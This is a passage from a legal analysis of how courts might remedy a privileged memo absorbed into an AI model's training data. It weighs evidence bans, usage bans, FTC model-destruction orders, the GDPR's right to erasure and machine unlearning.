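| Destruction of the model | Rule 26(b)(5)(B) for an adapter that holds a copy; nothing in the discovery rules for a provider's shared model | Opponent for an adapter; provider and its customers for a shared model | Copies destroyed and use ended |

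Only the first order, the ban on evidence, protects the privilege itself, so a judge would normally combine it with another. On its own, it would not prevent the main danger, which is that the opponent would use the memo to decide what to demand in negotiations. The opponent would have no reason to show that advice to a jury. The ban matters more if the opponent offers the model's work at trial, such as an AI-drafted analysis attacking the company's main defense. The judge could then require the opponent to show an independent source for the analysis, as prosecutors must under *Kastigar*.

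A filter needs supervision. A special master could hold the privileged memo, agree on the blocking rules with the provider's engineer and review a sample of the model's answers. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), recommend that an order relying on filters state that the filters meet a duty to control outputs, not a duty to delete. They would also require the provider to document its tests of what remains in the model.

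The ban on using the model is the most practical order for version C, because it requires nothing from the provider. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, the judge barred the use of AI on confidential files but let Tillman use it for other work. Here the ban would have to cover all work on the lawsuit, since the memo may influence an answer even when the prompt contains nothing confidential. The order should name the model's version and cover the opponent's lawyers, employees and experts. It should also require them to ask their software vendors which models their products use, because a vendor may have built the same model into its product.

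A monetary award can punish a breach or pay for the clean-up, but it doesn't remove anything. The Northern District of California's *Tentative Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (October 2025) proposed to sanction plaintiffs' lawyers for violating a protective order by disclosing documents to the Department of Labor. In the memo example, however, an opponent that submitted the memo before the clawback notice may have broken no order, because the duties in Rule 26(b)(5)(B) begin with the notice and no order restricted AI. The opponent's lawyers might still face sanctions if they recognized the memo as privileged and kept quiet.

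A replacement date suits providers that release new models regularly. Hutson and colleagues discuss a proposal to batch deletion requests and handle them in a scheduled retraining. The provider could then certify that the next model's training data exclude the memo. If the trial is due first, the replacement will come too late to help, and the court will still need the ban.

### The FTC's orders to destroy models

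The main American precedents for destroying models come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy to the agency's case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data. The best-known example is the 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts.

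Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, all "face embeddings", meaning numbers computed from a person's face, unless the user had consented to them
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric data

For each deletion, Everalbum had to file a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to keep records showing compliance, produce documents within ten days of a request and let the FTC interview willing staff. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC promised to publish the compliance report due after a year. The order did not require an independent test of any model, and none was needed to show that a trace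 had gone from the weights, because the company had to destroy the weights.

The Everalbum order let the company keep material that another law or court order required it to preserve, including evidence in pending litigation. The company had to describe what it was keeping and identify the legal reason. Once that reason ended, it had 30 days to swear that it had deleted the material. A clawback order could use the same wording, since duties to delete and to preserve conflict there too.

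World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra as saying the remedy was meant to make Everalbum forfeit "the fruits of its deception". He called it a correction to earlier practice. According to JOLT Digest, he contrasted it with settlements of $170 million with Google and $5 billion with Facebook, which let both companies keep models built on improperly obtained data.

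The next year the FTC used the remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without parental consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes a $1.5 million penalty and an order that required the companies to destroy any model developed even partly from the data and, again, to provide a sworn statement. The agency had not alleged that the companies trained any model on the data, and nobody had identified a model the order would cover. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition on its customers, also agreed to tell third parties to delete the customers' images and any algorithms developed from them. That duty resembles a recipient's duty to retrieve a document it has passed on.

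The agency has since become more reluctant. In December 2025 it set aside its order against the AI company Rytr (Krawiec, *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*). Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Neither a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy nor a March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid required deletion.

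The OkCupid case led a company the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing to delete models. In 2014 OkCupid had given user photos to Clarifai, which trained face-recognition models on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos. Nine days later it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models. Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them.

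### Why those orders fit a single memo poorly

Clarifai is the closest of these companies to the provider in version C, but the comparison is weak. Clarifai's founder asked OkCupid for the photos for training, whereas the provider never asked for the memo, and its model is no more valuable for having learned from it. Taking away the gains from wrongdoing makes little sense when the provider did nothing wrong and gained almost nothing.

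The FTC orders are also settlements, so no judge had to decide whether destruction was justified. Their wording would be far too broad for a shared model. If the memo supplied 1,000 of the 10 trillion training tokens, or one ten-billionth of the data, the model would still have been developed "in part" from the memo.

The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend, whose work Hutson and colleagues discuss, proposes that courts consider the defendant's culpability, how much the tainted data contributed to the model, and whether a less drastic remedy exists. All three factors count against destroying the shared model. However, the data's contribution to the model is a poor measure of harm, because one sentence about a $3 million ceiling adds almost nothing to a model and could still cost the company a great deal. Most of that harm would come through one opponent, and the court can bar that opponent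 from using the model.

If the adapter in version B holds a copy of the memo, the ordinary clawback rule already applies to it, so the company does not need an FTC precedent.

### The court's power over the provider

Under Civil Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and others "in active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice of the order. The Everalbum order used the same phrase. A provider doesn't meet that description merely by continuing to run a service that the opponent once used. The company would have a much stronger argument if the provider knew of a ban and helped the opponent get around it.

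A protective order under Rule 26(c) doesn't provide a remedy against an AI provider unless the provider agrees to its terms. A provider that ignores a Rule 45 subpoena without adequate excuse risks contempt, but a subpoena is only a way to get evidence and doesn't authorize the court to order retraining.

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialed from certain lines. The Court stressed that the help was easy to give and the company would be paid for it. Blocking the opponent's account might be a comparable burden. Retraining a model that serves millions of people would be a much greater one, and nothing in that decision suggests that a private litigant could demand it to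 recover one document.

The company could instead sue the provider for misusing a trade secret. It would first have to show that the memo is a trade secret, meaning that the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret and that its secrecy has economic value. A court might doubt the economic value, because a settlement ceiling is valuable only to one opponent and only during the dispute.

Even if the memo qualified as a trade secret, both the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and the uniform act that most states have adopted protect people who receive a secret by accident. They are liable for later using or disclosing it only if, before materially changing their position, they knew or had reason to know that it was a secret acquired by accident or mistake. The date on which the company notifies the provider therefore matters. If the notice arrives before training, a provider that trains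 on the memo anyway takes a legal risk. If it arrives afterward, the provider can argue that an expensive training run was a material change of position. In exceptional circumstances, the court may then allow continued use in return for a reasonable royalty, which would compensate the company but not remove the memo.

A court has much more power once the provider is a defendant. The Munich court could forbid OpenAI from reproducing song lyrics in its models because GEMA had sued OpenAI itself and proved copyright infringement.

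### Erasure under European data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly to the provider. Article 17 lets people require an organization to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, whether or not a lawsuit is under way. The organization normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

It was unclear whether this right applied to a model's weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. The test resembles the one proposed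 earlier for deciding whether weights hold a copy of a document.

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the opinion allows European regulators to fine the developer, restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the data set. If erasing only that part isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole data set or the model itself, if that is proportionate.

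In its best-known cases since then, Italy's regulator has imposed milder measures and has not ordered the destruction of a model. Days after the opinion, it announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a public information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, €5 million.

Hutson and colleagues say regulators have not settled how completely a model must forget. A regulator might accept reasonable efforts with the best available method, but would probably reject them if the model could still produce the home address of the person whose data it was meant to forget. Marino and colleagues identify a similar gap in the EU's AI Act. They read its data-quality rules for high-risk systems as applying to the data set, and leave open whether a provider that repairs the data must also remove the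 old data's effect from models already trained on it.

The GDPR would help the company only slightly. It protects living people, so it gives a company no right to have its own legal advice erased. A lawyer named in the memo might be able to have her name removed, but that wouldn't cover the recommendation to settle below $3 million.

### Unlearning as a partial remedy

Writers who consider unlearning as a legal remedy disagree less than their starting points suggest. Su Li's law-firm note *Machine Unlearning* (not the paper on sharded training with the same title) compares it to restitution, which restores what someone has wrongly taken. Removing private data from a model would be like a trespasser leaving the land or a thief returning the goods. Li says no legal opinion had yet adopted the remedy, but courts might if it becomes affordable and practical.

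Comparing clawback to the return of stolen property works better for an adapter than for a shared model. Because a provider can't hand back what a model has learned, it can only try to produce the model that would have existed without the privileged documents. The court then has to decide whether the provider succeeded.

Achille and colleagues, who all listed an Amazon affiliation, describe a range of technical choices but do not argue that courts should order any of them. They call the removal of data and its effects "an additional option", alongside careful collection and record-keeping. One of their methods, differential privacy, would reduce the need for a remedy by adding noise during training so that each document has at most a small effect on the model. It uses the same ε as certified removal but applies it in advance.

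A provider that had trained this way could answer a clawback request by citing a mathematical limit on the memo's influence. That limit, set by ε, weakens when a text is repeated because ε grows in proportion to the number of copies. If ε is 0.1 for one memo, it is 6 for the 60 copies in the e-mail thread, which is too high to rule anything out. Achille and colleagues also said in 2024 that nobody had tested the method on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

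Hutson and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that unlearning can leave traces, that current methods often can't prove success, and that repeated removals may damage a model. They also worry that developers will take less care over what they collect if they believe they can always unlearn it. That concern is realistic, since Nee's *Privacy engineering for AI machine learning* presents unlearning and saved checkpoints to companies as ways to reduce the risk of a deletion order.

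Hutson and colleagues still recommend unlearning as one part of a proportionate settlement. Their suggested wording would require a company to remove the data from the model if feasible and to delete the model if not. If the company missed its deadline, the deletion requirement would apply automatically. The order would also cover models derived from the first one. Such an order would give companies a reason to design models from which they can remove data.

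That wording would work almost unchanged for version B. The opponent could have 30 days to prove that it has replaced the adapter, and would otherwise have to sequester or destroy it. For version C, automatic deletion would punish the provider's other customers for a mistake made by two litigants, and the court probably couldn't order it anyway. A better fallback is to ban the opponent from using the model, starting immediately and lasting until the opponent proves removal, the provider replaces the model with one trained without the memo, or the case ends. If a supplier later sues the company, the company can ask for the same ban in that lawsuit.
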